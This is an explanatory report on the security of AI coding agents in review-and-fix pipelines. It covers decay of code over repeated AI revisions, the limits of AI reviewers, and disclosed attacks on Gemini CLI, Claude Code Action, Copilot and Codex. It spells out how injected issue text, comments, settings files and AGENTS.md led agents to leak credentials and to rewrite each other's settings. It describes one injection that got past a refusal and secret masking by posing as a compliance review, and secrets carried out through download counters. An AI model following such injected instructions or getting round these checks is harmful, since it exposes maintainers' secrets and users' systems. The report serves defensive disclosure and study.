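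*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a replication, also found that code becomes less secure over repeated revisions. After ten rounds of revision with GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 sequences had more vulnerabilities than the original code. Prompts that explicitly asked for security reduced this to 28.6%. Experiments across three models showed the same pattern, but the main figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. How quickly code decays with the leading models of 2026 is still unknown.

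The researchers then added a gate that rejected any revision with new static analysis alerts. They checked for hidden damage, where a revision removes or weakens a protection without triggering an alert. It occurred in 12.5% of sequences without the gate and 20.8% with it. Static analysis detects known insecure patterns, and deleting a check may not leave such a pattern in the code. However, the difference could be only a few sequences, and the researchers relied on a model to identify the hidden damage.

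They reduced the rate to 2.1% by listing the code's existing protections and rejecting any revision that removed one. They also required the tests to pass, allowed no new alerts and limited the size of each change. In the upload library, the list of protections would include the check that files stay inside the upload folder. A fix agent could still move or improve that check, but couldn't remove it while responding to an unrelated comment.

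### What the decay implies for review-and-fix loops

A fix agent that answers a specific comment has a narrower task than a model told to "make this code better". Its loop may also include tests, and the loop stops when the reviewer has no more findings. The rates for GPT-4o are therefore probably too high for such a loop. But the code can still decay, because every round gives the model another chance to rewrite code that was already correct.

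Even a small risk per round adds up. Suppose each revision has a 3% chance of removing an important check and no later round restores it. The chance that the check is gone after *n* rounds is

1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which is 9% after three rounds and 26% after ten. A reviewer who reads only the latest edit may see nothing wrong with it, since an earlier round removed the check. Comparing the final version with the code as it was before the loop started would reveal the loss.

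Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. Cursor also caps Bugbot Autofix at three, but doesn't require anyone to look at the result. The researchers didn't test different limits, so three is a reasonable precaution but has no special significance. A loop that stops early can still produce a bad patch, and a reviewer that always finds something to criticise may cause more damage than one that ignores minor problems.

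### What each check can see

Each of the usual checks compares a patch with something different, which determines the errors it can find.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The original exploit | Whether the reported attack still works | The same flaw on another path or with another input |
| Regression tests | Whether features that worked before still work | Security flaws and behaviour without a test |
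| Static analysis | Whether the code matches a known insecure pattern | Missing protections and flaws specific to the project |
| A second model | Whether the change makes sense in context | Subtle errors, including those the first model made |

Rerunning the original exploit gives the most direct evidence that a patch did something useful. In the upload library, it would confirm that the web form now rejects the unsafe name. But a patch would also pass this test if it left the archive route open or blocked only that exact name. Testers can catch more faulty patches by trying several variants of the exploit and every route to the same operation. Keeping some variants hidden from the fix agent also helps, because the agent might otherwise write a guard for each one.

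Regression tests mainly protect against changed behaviour. They would catch a patch that rejects ordinary file names, provided the tests include some. They can't replace testing a patch against the exploit, as *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows for programs that pass a model's output to something sensitive, such as a database. In its analysis of failures, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the regression tests but not both. Many of them filtered particular words out of the model's output, which can block legitimate requests and still let a differently worded attack through.

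Static analysis works without an exploit or a test, so it can find new vulnerabilities that nobody was looking for, but it also raises many false alarms. In the SWE-bench comparison, the three tools reported 1,440 new findings in Llama's patches, and the researchers confirmed 135 of them. In the developers' patches, they confirmed 12 of 1,398. A fix agent that tries to clear every alert would make many unnecessary edits, each with its own risk. When an alert disappears after a fix, the code may be safe, or it may just no longer match the tool's pattern.

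A second model reviewing the patch can in principle detect all of these problems, such as another route that needs the same check or a protection that the patch removes. Unlike the other checks, though, this review produces an assessment without running anything.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

The FLAWED graders caught only about 10% of the counting errors in the Copy Fail patches. The faulty official fix probably misled them, and a confident description of what a patch should do could mislead a review agent in the same way.

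Salesforce tested a similar skill with VIBEPASS, a set of 173 cases based on 76 programming problems. The programs looked nearly correct, and the faulty ones had a median success rate of 71%. Salesforce asked 12 leading models to judge whether a program was faulty, write a test that exposed the fault, and use that diagnosis to repair it. It concluded that the models couldn't do this reliably.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, in which a reviewer removed nearly every password-stealing function. The results probably differ because a password stealer stands out in a short Python exercise, whereas a counting error or a missing second check is in code that belongs there. SWEADV's judges faced the same difficulty because each weakness came with a plausible reason, and they missed more than half of the hostile patches.

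The programs in VIBEPASS are small exercises, mostly of medium or high difficulty, whereas a reviewer in a real project has more context and more code to read. The FLAWED graders judged complex security patches. Neither experiment tested Bugbot or Devin Review on everyday pull requests, where many changes are easier to judge. Their results are still reason enough not to treat a model's approval as proof, especially if that approval can lead to a merge.

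Having the reviewer run the code could help. In response to the FLAWED results, Anthropic told 1Password that verification should rely more on execution than on inspection, with experts as the final reviewers. For the upload library, a review agent that suspects a flaw in the archive route could build an archive with an unsafe name and try it. If the file ends up outside the folder, the maintainer has a reproducible result and doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning.

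### How much a second check adds

Suppose a project uses two checks on its automated fixes. One catches 40% of bad fixes and the other catches 55%. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example. The first check misses 60% and the second misses 45%, so if their errors are independent, the share of bad fixes that pass both is

0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27,

or 27%. But if the weaker check catches only fixes that the stronger one would have caught anyway, 45% still pass, and the project has gained nothing from the weaker check. At the other extreme, two checks that never catch the same fix would let through only 5%.

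The effect on the merged code also depends on how many fixes are bad before checking. In FLAWED's proportions, 54 of every 100 patches leave the software vulnerable and 46 don't. If the checks never reject a good patch, then with independent errors about 15 bad patches pass along with the 46 good ones, so 24% of the accepted patches are bad. With complete overlap, about 24 bad patches pass, and 35% of the accepted patches are bad.

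Two models that read the same patch and description are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and more so if one of them wrote the patch. Tim Jarrett, a vice president at the code-scanning company Veracode, told CyberScoop that the volume of AI-written code will make automated review necessary, preferably with a different tool from the one that wrote the code. A different model may have different weaknesses, but both models can accept the same wrong diagnosis. A test that runs a variant of the exploit doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so it is more likely to catch what a model has missed.

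A project can measure the overlap on its own code by collecting past fixes that turned out to be wrong, including some that passed the tests at the time. The maintainers run both checks on all of them and count the bad fixes that the first check misses but the second catches.

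## Security researchers' tests of real products

Between September 2025 and August 2026, security researchers attacked coding agents as vendors ship them, sometimes using workflows from the vendors' own repositories. The experiments described earlier tested models in set-ups that researchers had built, or patches that nobody had merged. Most of the attacks aimed to steal the agent's credentials or take control of the machine it runs on, rather than to produce a bad patch, because a stolen write token lets an attacker change the code without any agent's help.

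Most of the attacks began with a prompt injection, but the weakness that let the attacker's material do damage varied, so the repairs differ too.

### A stranger's issue in the prompt

Google used its coding agent, Gemini CLI, to sort new issues in the agent's own GitHub repository. The workflow copied each issue's title and body into Gemini's prompt. Google's one precaution was to pass the text through environment variables. This keeps the workflow from accidentally running a stranger's text as a command, but Gemini still reads the text and may follow instructions in it.

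Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the security company Aikido exploited this in 2025. The test issue described a broken login button and contained extra instructions. Gemini followed them and wrote two credentials, its own access key and the workflow's GitHub token, into the body of the issue. It also had access to a third credential, for Google's cloud. Aikido ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so no real Google secret leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

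Permission to edit issues, which seems like one of the mildest a project can give an agent, was enough here to publish a secret, because anyone can read an issue in a public repository.

Claude Code Action and codex-action block outsiders by default, so an outsider can try the same thing only if a project loosens those settings. Daelman reports that if a project opens Claude Code Action to everyone, an attacker can almost always get a powerful GitHub token out of it. This holds even if the workflow never copies the issue into the prompt, since Claude can fetch the issue with its own tools. A Codex workflow becomes vulnerable only if the project both admits everyone and turns off a protection that removes the agent's administrator rights on the machine.

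Aikido says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them. It had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found. The company sells a scanner that detects the pattern.

In April 2026, Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control", which he developed with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text in GitHub comments could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. One programmer's mistake is unlikely to explain the vulnerability, since the same approach worked on products from three companies. Claude Code Security Review is a review agent, so if it is hijacked, a fix agent later in the pipeline may act on what it writes.

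### Secrets within reach

A hijacked agent can leak only what it can read. Claude Code needs an Anthropic key to run, so every workflow that uses it contains at least one secret worth stealing. When a project lets people without write access trigger Claude Code Action, the action removes such secrets from the environment of the programs Claude starts.

Microsoft found a gap in this protection and published it in June 2026. Shell commands ran in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system, with the secrets removed. But the tool Claude uses to read files ran inside Claude Code's own process, which still had the key. Linux makes a process's environment available as a file, so Claude could open that file and read the key.

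The researchers tested this in their own lab, using a workflow open to people without write access so that Anthropic's protection was active. They placed the injection in the kind of text a stranger can post in an issue or comment. Claude also usually refuses to print a credential, and GitHub blanks out text that looks like a known type of key. Microsoft's injection bypassed both safeguards by presenting the request as a compliance review and having Claude alter the key slightly before printing it. An attacker could then collect the key from a comment, a web request or a public log, depending on what the workflow allowed. In a public repository, the attacker can check what the workflow allows in advance because the workflow file is also public.

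Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code 2.1.128 on 5 May. The fix stops the reading tool from opening several sensitive system files. As Microsoft describes it, it doesn't move the tool into the sandbox, where the key wouldn't have been present.

### Settings that another agent can write

In Aikido's and Microsoft's tests, the same agent read the stranger's text and leaked the secret. An attack can also pass from one agent to another through a file.

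Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, often so that the second can review the first one's work. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a September 2025 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, shows how one agent can compromise the other when they share a folder. Injected text hijacks GitHub Copilot, which then edits Claude Code's settings file to add an MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it runs the attacker's program. Claude can then change Copilot's settings in the same way, which Rehberger calls agents "freeing" each other.

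The agents don't send each other messages in this attack. A trigger gate can't help because the developer starts Claude Code personally. A maintainer of the upload library who asks Claude to check Copilot's patch as a precaution would set off the attack.

Rehberger had earlier shown that several agents could rewrite their own settings. Some vendors responded by making their agents ask before doing so, but Copilot could still write to the settings of other companies' agents. When Rehberger reported the new attack to Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the company judged it not severe enough to fix immediately, though it might improve the protections later.

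He recommends that agents ask before writing to any file or folder whose name begins with a dot, since most agents keep their settings there. The rule is practical because a vendor can apply it without a list of every competitor's files. But it would miss AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which hold a project's standing instructions to coding agents, because neither name begins with a dot.

Hostile settings can also arrive in a pull request. When someone called Claude Code Action on a pull request, it worked from the contributor's branch, read the settings file there, and started any MCP server listed in it. A maintainer who asked Claude to look at a stranger's change could therefore run the stranger's program, with access to the workflow's secrets. The trigger gate did not prevent this, because the maintainer was allowed to start Claude. Tenable (2026), a security company, reported the flaw to Anthropic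 in February and gives the fixed version as 1.0.78. Debian's *CVE-2026-47751*, a record of what appears to be the same flaw, gives 1.0.74 and describes the fix as restoring the settings files, presumably from the project's own branch. Cursor's Bugbot avoids the problem by never reading its settings from the pull request.

Gemini CLI had a similar weakness. According to Miggo's copy of Google's advisory, the tool automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it whenever it ran unattended. Google changed this in April 2026, although it expected the change to break some existing workflows.

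### A workspace shared by two runs of Codex

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories, with the default settings. He disclosed the findings in July 2026 and presented the details at the Black Hat security conference in August. Of these demonstrations, his OpenAI finding comes closest to an attack on an agent chain.

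An attendee's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, describe a workflow that OpenAI used to label new issues. The workflow ran Codex twice. The first run read a stranger's issue and classified it. An ordinary program then checked that the classification was valid, and the second run applied the label using a GitHub token. OpenAI had evidently considered prompt injection, because the first run had no token and the second received only the checked classification.

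But both runs worked in the same folder. The first could leave an AGENTS.md file there, and Codex loads that file as instructions whenever it starts. The second run therefore treated the attacker's text as the project's own rules. The check between the two runs worked correctly but didn't stop the attack, because it examined only the classification and not the files in the folder.

According to the notes, the first agent had no tools, yet it wrote a file. Its instructions may have told it not to use tools while the sandbox still allowed it to write. That explanation fits OpenAI's fix, which made the sandbox read-only. OpenAI also split the workflow into two jobs, each with a fresh copy of the code, and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects.

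Checking the text that one agent hands to the next covers only one of the routes between them. Running the agents on separate machines closes off the shared folder, but the first agent can still pass on a file by committing it to a branch that the second agent checks out, as a review agent or fix agent normally does.

### Approval by the agent itself

Users can set a coding agent to ask before it runs each command. Because constant questions are tiresome, Claude Code and Codex also offer modes in which the software assesses each command and asks only about those it classes as risky. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, attacked this risk assessment in a July 2026 report.

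Suppose the upload library uses an outside package to unpack archives, and a maintainer asks Claude Code to check the package for vulnerabilities. In the institute's test, the attacker controls such a package. Its documentation presents a script as a normal part of the project's security checks. The script refers to familiar checking tools but also starts a hidden program, and the package includes harmless code that appears to be that program's source. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* explains that the agent concludes the script is safe and part of the job and runs it without asking, which starts the attacker's code on the maintainer's computer.

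The agent was vulnerable because the attacker wrote most of the evidence it used to judge the script. A person who asked for the review might also have approved the script, but would have had a chance to question why reading a package required running it.

Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov, who wrote the report, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5, all on Linux. The attack needed no plug-ins or special settings. Anthropic had fixed the flaw that Microsoft found in Claude Code version 2.1.128, but the attack still worked on versions up to 2.1.199. This is unsurprising, because the fix stopped Claude from reading certain files and did not limit which scripts it would run.

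The researchers say that neither company's disclosure policy covers this kind of finding. They reported it to both companies anyway and offered to help verify it. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no fix from either.

### Safe to run, then published

Meged's main argument in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* is that the vulnerabilities were in the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands, checks permissions and handles the results. He says that prompt injection only delivered his attacks, which exploited how the harness decided what to trust and how one decision fed into the next.

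In Meged's example, two decisions together leak a secret, though he says "neither decision is wrong alone." One part of the harness approves a command because it looks safe, and another publishes the command's output by default.

In the upload library, an issue might ask Claude to read a file while diagnosing a bug. The harness approves the command because reading a file changes nothing, then posts the results publicly so that the maintainers can follow Claude's work. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the approval only establishes that the command is safe to run, and the output is published as if it had also been found safe for the public to read, without anyone checking whether the file contains a secret.

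According to the notes on his talk, Meged broke Claude Code Action three times in about three months, each time after Anthropic had fixed the previous flaw.

| Round | What the harness accepted as safe | What happened later | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Git command that passed 23 checks for suspicious text | Git treated one of the command's options as a program to run | Removed most access to shell commands |
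| 2 | Commands that only read files | A reporting feature published the results on the workflow run's page | Closed that output |
| 3 | Web requests to about 98 well-known sites | One site's public download counters recorded the agent's requests | A third patch |

The second round matches his example most closely. Claude Code automatically approved more than 40 reading commands. A separate list confined such commands to the project's folder, but it left some out, and those could read any file on the machine. Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model because it had never meant the list as a security barrier, but said it would be interested in a way to get data out. Meged then found that the reporting feature could send data out.

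For the third round, the researcher needed another way to get secrets out. The approved sites included one where anyone can publish files and see how often people download them. The agent could encode a secret in the public download counts by choosing which files to request, without contacting an attacker's server.

The notes describe an attacker who opens an issue and tags Claude, but they don't explain how the attacker gets past the write-access check that Claude Code Action applies by default. If a maintainer had to tag Claude, the attack would be harder to carry out than the notes suggest. Other researchers have shown that this check could fail, as RyotaK did with the way it handled bots.

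In Gemini CLI, Google had tried to keep secrets from the agent by running its commands in a second process with a cleaned environment. But the second process could still read the environment of the first, which contained the secrets. Google also had a list of permitted commands, but the software checked the list only when it registered the tools, not when a command ran. A stranger could therefore open one issue and obtain the secrets, which gave write access to a repository with more than 100,000 stars. Meged had used the configuration that Google's documentation recommended for workflows that read untrusted text.

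Another team found the same kind of mistake in Claude Code Action. In the flaw that Jha describes, two checks worked but used different labeling events. The permission check used the event in which a maintainer labeled an issue. The second check was supposed to exclude comments written after that event, but it used the newest event with the same label. A collaborator without write access could add a comment and reapply the label, and the comment then counted as part of what the maintainer had approved. In the test, the maintainer had asked Claude to copy a value from the discussion, so the attacker only had to supply that value and didn't need a hostile instruction.

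Most of these handoffs are between parts of one product. Only the OpenAI case involves a handoff from one agent's run to another's. Still, a chain of several companies' products has more places where one part relies on another's decision, and no single vendor sees all of them.

### Specific repairs and the design underneath

The vendors quickly fixed most of the problems researchers reported. Google fixed the one Aikido found in four days, and Anthropic fixed the one Microsoft found in six. Anthropic also fixed the core issue behind RyotaK's bypass of its bot check within four days, according to The Hacker News (2026). Version 1.0.94 includes the later hardening.

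Meged thinks this kind of repair leaves the underlying exposure in place. He told Help Net Security that each patch changed what counted as safe, which showed him where to look next. Anthropic paid him a bounty in every round, which he calls the right thing to do. But he thinks paying for one bypass at a time signals that a problem is fixed when the design still allows it. He doesn't accuse the company of careless work, and says each patch closed the hole it was meant to close.

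Three breaks in a row are good evidence for his view. Google's history also supports it, because Google had already fixed Aikido's finding in Gemini CLI's issue workflow when it published the April 2026 advisory, which covers Meged's different route to the secrets. The patches did limit the attacker, though. In the first round Meged could run any program on the machine, and by the third he was reading a secret out of download counters. He points out that the later attacks were also harder to detect, so a project that relies on noticing a theft may have gained little.

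He wants harnesses to check trust again when a later component uses a result. A command that only reads files would then lose its "safe" label once its output was about to go on a public page. The proposal is sound but limited, because a late check can still fail, as Microsoft's test shows. GitHub's scanner already examines text just before publication, and it missed the key because Claude had altered it. A check on where the text came from, rather than what it looked like, would have been harder to evade.

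Two of the vendors did more than patch a single hole. Google rated the Gemini CLI flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity (OSV, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, 2026), and changed how the agent decides what to trust in unattended runs. OpenAI's separate jobs no longer share a folder, so the fix doesn't depend on predicting which file an attacker would use. Meged acknowledges that some vendors have made meaningful improvements since his reports.

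Khlaaf and Milanov take the result in their AI Now report as a reason to doubt that such agents are safe for defensive security work, since the access that makes them useful is also what an attacker needs. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI told Infosecurity Magazine that training can't remove the weakness, but he thought the researchers' conclusion was too broad. He blames a particular set-up, in which one process reads untrusted material, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to stop it. In his view, splitting those powers would leave room for defensive use. His argument is more useful to a maintainer because it identifies something to change, but it doesn't show that the automatic modes are safe as Khlaaf and Milanov tested them. Mahammadli also says that more advanced models sometimes detected inconsistencies in the planted material and ran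 it anyway, so waiting for a better model may not help.

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, says that the vendors have patched all of Meged's vulnerabilities. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that other organisations may still be exposed if they run Codex in several passes as OpenAI did. Both can be true, since OpenAI can split the jobs in its own repository but not in anyone else's. Projects that have opened their agents to everyone, or that still run an old version of Claude Code Action, may also still be exposed.

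Other findings had no announced fix. Microsoft hadn't committed to one when Rehberger published his post. The AI Now attack depends on a judgement that the automatic modes are meant to make, so there may be no single bug to fix. Anthropic rated the label flaw as high severity, but Jha knew of no confirmed fixed version as of 24 August 2026. Until there is one, he advises projects to let only people with write access apply the label that starts Claude.

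### What one successful attack proves

A demonstration proves that an attack can work on a particular version with particular settings. Meged's tests used the vendor's own repository and default configuration, so the vendor can't blame the failure on a careless customer. This makes the results more relevant to a working project than success rates measured on AutoGen in 2024.

These tests don't show how often an injection succeeds. A researcher can reword an injection until the agent obeys and then publish the version that worked, and the write-ups generally omit the number of failed attempts. An injection that worked once may also fail later on the same model.

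A low success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. If an injection succeeded 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success, though a maintainer might notice 20 strange issues.

A demonstration also cannot show how many projects are exposed. Help Net Security mentions that millions of people install Claude Code, but many of them run it on their own computers and have no workflow that a stranger could reach. Finding the flaws also took skill. Microsoft first had an AI model search Claude Code Action for an hour without its source code, which produced nothing useful. The team found the gap after giving the model the code and directing its work.

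Like the attack on Cline, injection attempts that Microsoft saw against AI workflows in public repositories are evidence that people outside research companies are trying these attacks. The attempts led Microsoft to begin its own research. In one attempt, on a copy of a large documentation project, someone filed what looked like a feature request for diagnostics. It led the project's bot to add a hidden script to a page and propose the change in a pull request. If anyone had merged the change into the live site, the script would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which wording worked.

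## Incidents in real projects

The attempt Microsoft saw on the copied documentation project ended before anyone merged the change. Three incidents in 2026 reached projects that other people rely on. At Cline, an issue-sorting agent probably gave an attacker a way to reach a published package. An account calling itself an AI agent attacked seven public repositories. A security company blamed an automated fix for a flaw in a Snowflake project, but a person seems to have written the flawed code.

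In all three incidents, the damage spread mostly through ordinary automation, such as caches, tokens and release jobs. None is a documented case of one agent's output leading a second agent to write harmful code, the effect that several of the experiments measured.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is a coding agent that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. Most of the facts about its compromise come from *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, and from the company's *Post-mortem* (2026) by Saoud Rizwan.

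In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude Code Action read and sorted new issues. The workflow used `allowed_non_write_users` to let anyone trigger it, copied each issue's title into the prompt, and let Claude run shell commands. An outsider could therefore write a title that led Claude to install a package. Installing a package can run a bundled script before Claude has a chance to read it. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic key. He says Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt, but doesn't say how many he made.

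| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and receives only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in a suspicious way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the workflow and begins replacing its credentials |
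| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, of the command-line program |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Apart from its version number, Cline CLI 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites an estimate from the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads during the eight hours. It also reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Downloads include automated ones, so the number of people affected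 could be lower.

Rizwan calls the effect on users low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline's own code was unchanged. That is a fair description of what happened, but whoever published the package could have made it install anything, and the effect was low because that person chose OpenClaw.

### How a low-privilege agent could reach a release

Cline had restricted the agent's GitHub token so that it could read the code and edit issues but not push commits. The only secret Claude could access directly was the Anthropic key. The publishing credentials were in a different workflow, but the two workflows shared GitHub's cache.

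The cache saves time by letting a workflow store a folder of outside packages under a name, so that later workflows can retrieve it by that name instead of downloading the packages again. Workflows that run on a project's main branch share this storage, even if their authors never set up caching. The token's permissions to read or write code don't restrict access to the cache, so a job that can't change the project's code may still supply files that another job will run.

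Nobody can overwrite a cache entry, and Cline's issue workflow didn't have permission to delete one. But the cache is limited to 10 GB per repository unless the owner pays for more, and when it exceeds the limit, GitHub removes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker who could run commands in the issue workflow could fill the cache until GitHub removed the genuine packages, then store altered ones under the same names. According to Khan, this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began removing entries as soon as a cache exceeded the limit instead of once every 24 hours.

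At about 2 a.m. UTC, Cline's nightly release workflow would restore the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials for publishing Cline. The main release workflow didn't use the cache, but the nightly credentials could also publish the main releases. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension issue tokens per publisher, so a token for the nightly edition also covers the main one. npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, can limit a token to a single package, but Cline published both editions of its command-line program under one package name.

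Cline also required a maintainer to approve its production releases, but someone with a stolen token can bypass that approval by publishing a package outside Cline's workflow.

OpenAI's issue-labeling workflow had a similar weakness, in which two runs of Codex shared a folder. In both projects, someone had considered what the first agent's token allowed but overlooked a place where the agent could leave files for a more powerful job. Unlike OpenAI's, Cline's second job was an ordinary release script, so there was no second model that might have detected a problem.

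### The token that stayed active

Cline removed the vulnerable workflow within 30 minutes of Khan's publication and replaced the tokens for the two extension stores. On npm, someone deleted the wrong token. Rizwan explains that the team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens. The exposed token still worked but didn't appear on that page.

Cline had a second chance to discover the mistake on 10 February, when the anonymous sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for Open VSX, one of the extension stores. Khan passed the claim on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. It had also compared its published releases with its source code and found none that it hadn't authorised. That audit could show that nobody had used the token to publish, but it couldn't test the sender's claim that the token still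 worked.

Trying the old token would have shown directly whether npm still accepted it. Cline now requires such a check when it replaces a credential. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a record of the workflow run and source commit that produced it.

The sender was right about npm, but the claim about Open VSX remains unconfirmed. Cline maintains that it had properly replaced the Open VSX token on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised extension there.

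### How the attacker got the token

Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan published it. This can't be literally true, because Cline had removed the workflow by then. At most, someone had exploited the flaw earlier and kept the token.

Khan is more careful, writing that the publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same issue. His main evidence is the release jobs that failed around the start of February at a clean-up step that almost never fails. The failures match a fault he knows from Cacheract, his own published tool for demonstrating cache attacks. He concludes that someone successfully altered Cline's cache, perhaps with his tool. He calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says it's unclear whether the attacker used it.

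In Cline's account, Rizwan also doesn't identify an issue that carried the injection or a run that leaked the token. He describes in detail what an attacker could have done through the issue workflow, then moves to the day when a third party used the token. The public security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), mentions only a compromised token.

The inference is still strong. The workflow was open to everyone, the cache shows signs of tampering, and someone later misused the nightly job's token. It's less clear whether the person who altered the cache, the anonymous sender and the publisher of version 2.3.0 are the same person.

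Cline's slow response mattered more than that uncertainty. The suspicious failures began 30 days after Khan's first report. If they mark the theft, removing the workflow in the first weeks of January would probably have prevented it.

### hackerbot-claw and its seven targets

Less than two weeks after the Cline release, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw was attacking the workflows of well-known public projects. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates the campaign from 21 February to 2 March. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. According to its profile, it searched for and tested a catalogue of 47 kinds of weakness without help.

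Those claims come from the account itself, and its owner is unknown. Its activity fits a program that reads an error and tries again, but a determined person with some scripts could have done the same. On one project, awesome-go, the account made six attempts in 18 hours, and the first four failed.

Varun Sharma works at StepSecurity, which sells a product meant to block such attacks, but his post includes enough of the workflow logs for readers to tell what he confirmed from what he inferred.

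| Target | Weakness in the workflow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | Ran a contributor's code with the project's token | Confirmed, and the attacker took a token with write access |
| Akri | Ran a contributor's script when anyone posted a certain comment | Confirmed |
| Trivy | Ran a contributor's code with the project's secrets | Confirmed, and an attacker took over the repository |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Inserted a branch name into a shell command | Likely, because a step that should take milliseconds took over two minutes |
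| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Inserted file names into a shell command | Likely, because of a similar delay |
| RustPython | Inserted a branch name into a shell command | Partial, because the attacker's command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | Gave a review agent the contributor's instruction file | Failed, because the agent refused |

Sharma gives three different totals for the compromised projects: at least four of seven in the introduction, at least six in a later passage, and five in the summary. The post is dated 1 March but includes an attack from 2 March, so he evidently added to it as the campaign went on. The four are probably the first targets he examined, before he had details about Trivy. Adding Trivy makes five, and counting RustPython's partial result makes six.

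News reports have the same problem. Briefly's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives a count of five that includes RustPython, so its five can't be the same as Sharma's. The most cautious count is three confirmed compromises, two likely and one partial.

Six of the seven attacks didn't involve an AI agent on the defending side. They exploited mistakes that programmers knew about before coding agents existed. GitHub normally keeps secrets away from workflows that test strangers' pull requests, but its `pull_request_target` trigger runs a workflow with the project's own access. That is safe if the workflow doesn't run anything the contributor wrote, but the workflows in awesome-go and Trivy did. The other flaws came from inserting a stranger's text into a command or letting any commenter start a job.

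### Nineteen minutes at Trivy

The most serious case was Trivy, a widely used scanner for software vulnerabilities. On 28 February, a pull request from hackerbot-claw triggered one of the project's workflows, and the attacker obtained a personal access token. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the token to push a commit straight to the repository. In the commit message, they presented the theft as a favour and told the project it was now safe.

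According to Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, whoever held the token also made the repository private, put an empty one in its place, and deleted years of releases. An unauthorised file also appeared in an extension store under the name of Trivy's editor extension. Sharma reports that Aqua removed the file, revoked the token used to publish it, and restored the repository, but was still recovering old releases. Aqua said that people who installed Trivy through package managers or container images should be unaffected.

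Much of the difference between the Trivy and awesome-go incidents comes from how much each stolen token could access. The awesome-go token could also push code and merge pull requests, but it was the workflow's automatic token, which covers only one repository. Sharma describes what the attacker could have done with it but reports no actual change to the code.

The push to Trivy was also recorded under aqua-bot, the project's own bot account. A trigger gate that accepts trusted bots by name would have allowed the push.

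### The reviewer that refused

hackerbot-claw tried to manipulate the AI agent that reviewed pull requests for ambient-code/platform. The project told the agent, Claude Code, to start by reading CLAUDE.md, its file of standing instructions, which the workflow fetched from the contributor's branch. In one pull request, hackerbot-claw replaced 109 lines of project documentation with instructions to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

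Claude, running on Sonnet 4.6, identified the file as an attack at the top of its review. A second pull request presented similar instructions as the project's review policy. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39, and recommended closing both pull requests and requiring a maintainer to approve any future change to the instruction file.

The project had loosened nearly every setting that might have prevented the attempt. Its workflow was open to any GitHub user and gave Claude a token that could write to the repository. The log contained a warning that the run was bypassing the usual permission check. But a list of allowed commands limited Claude to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments. Sharma points out that Claude couldn't have committed the change even if the attack had fooled it.

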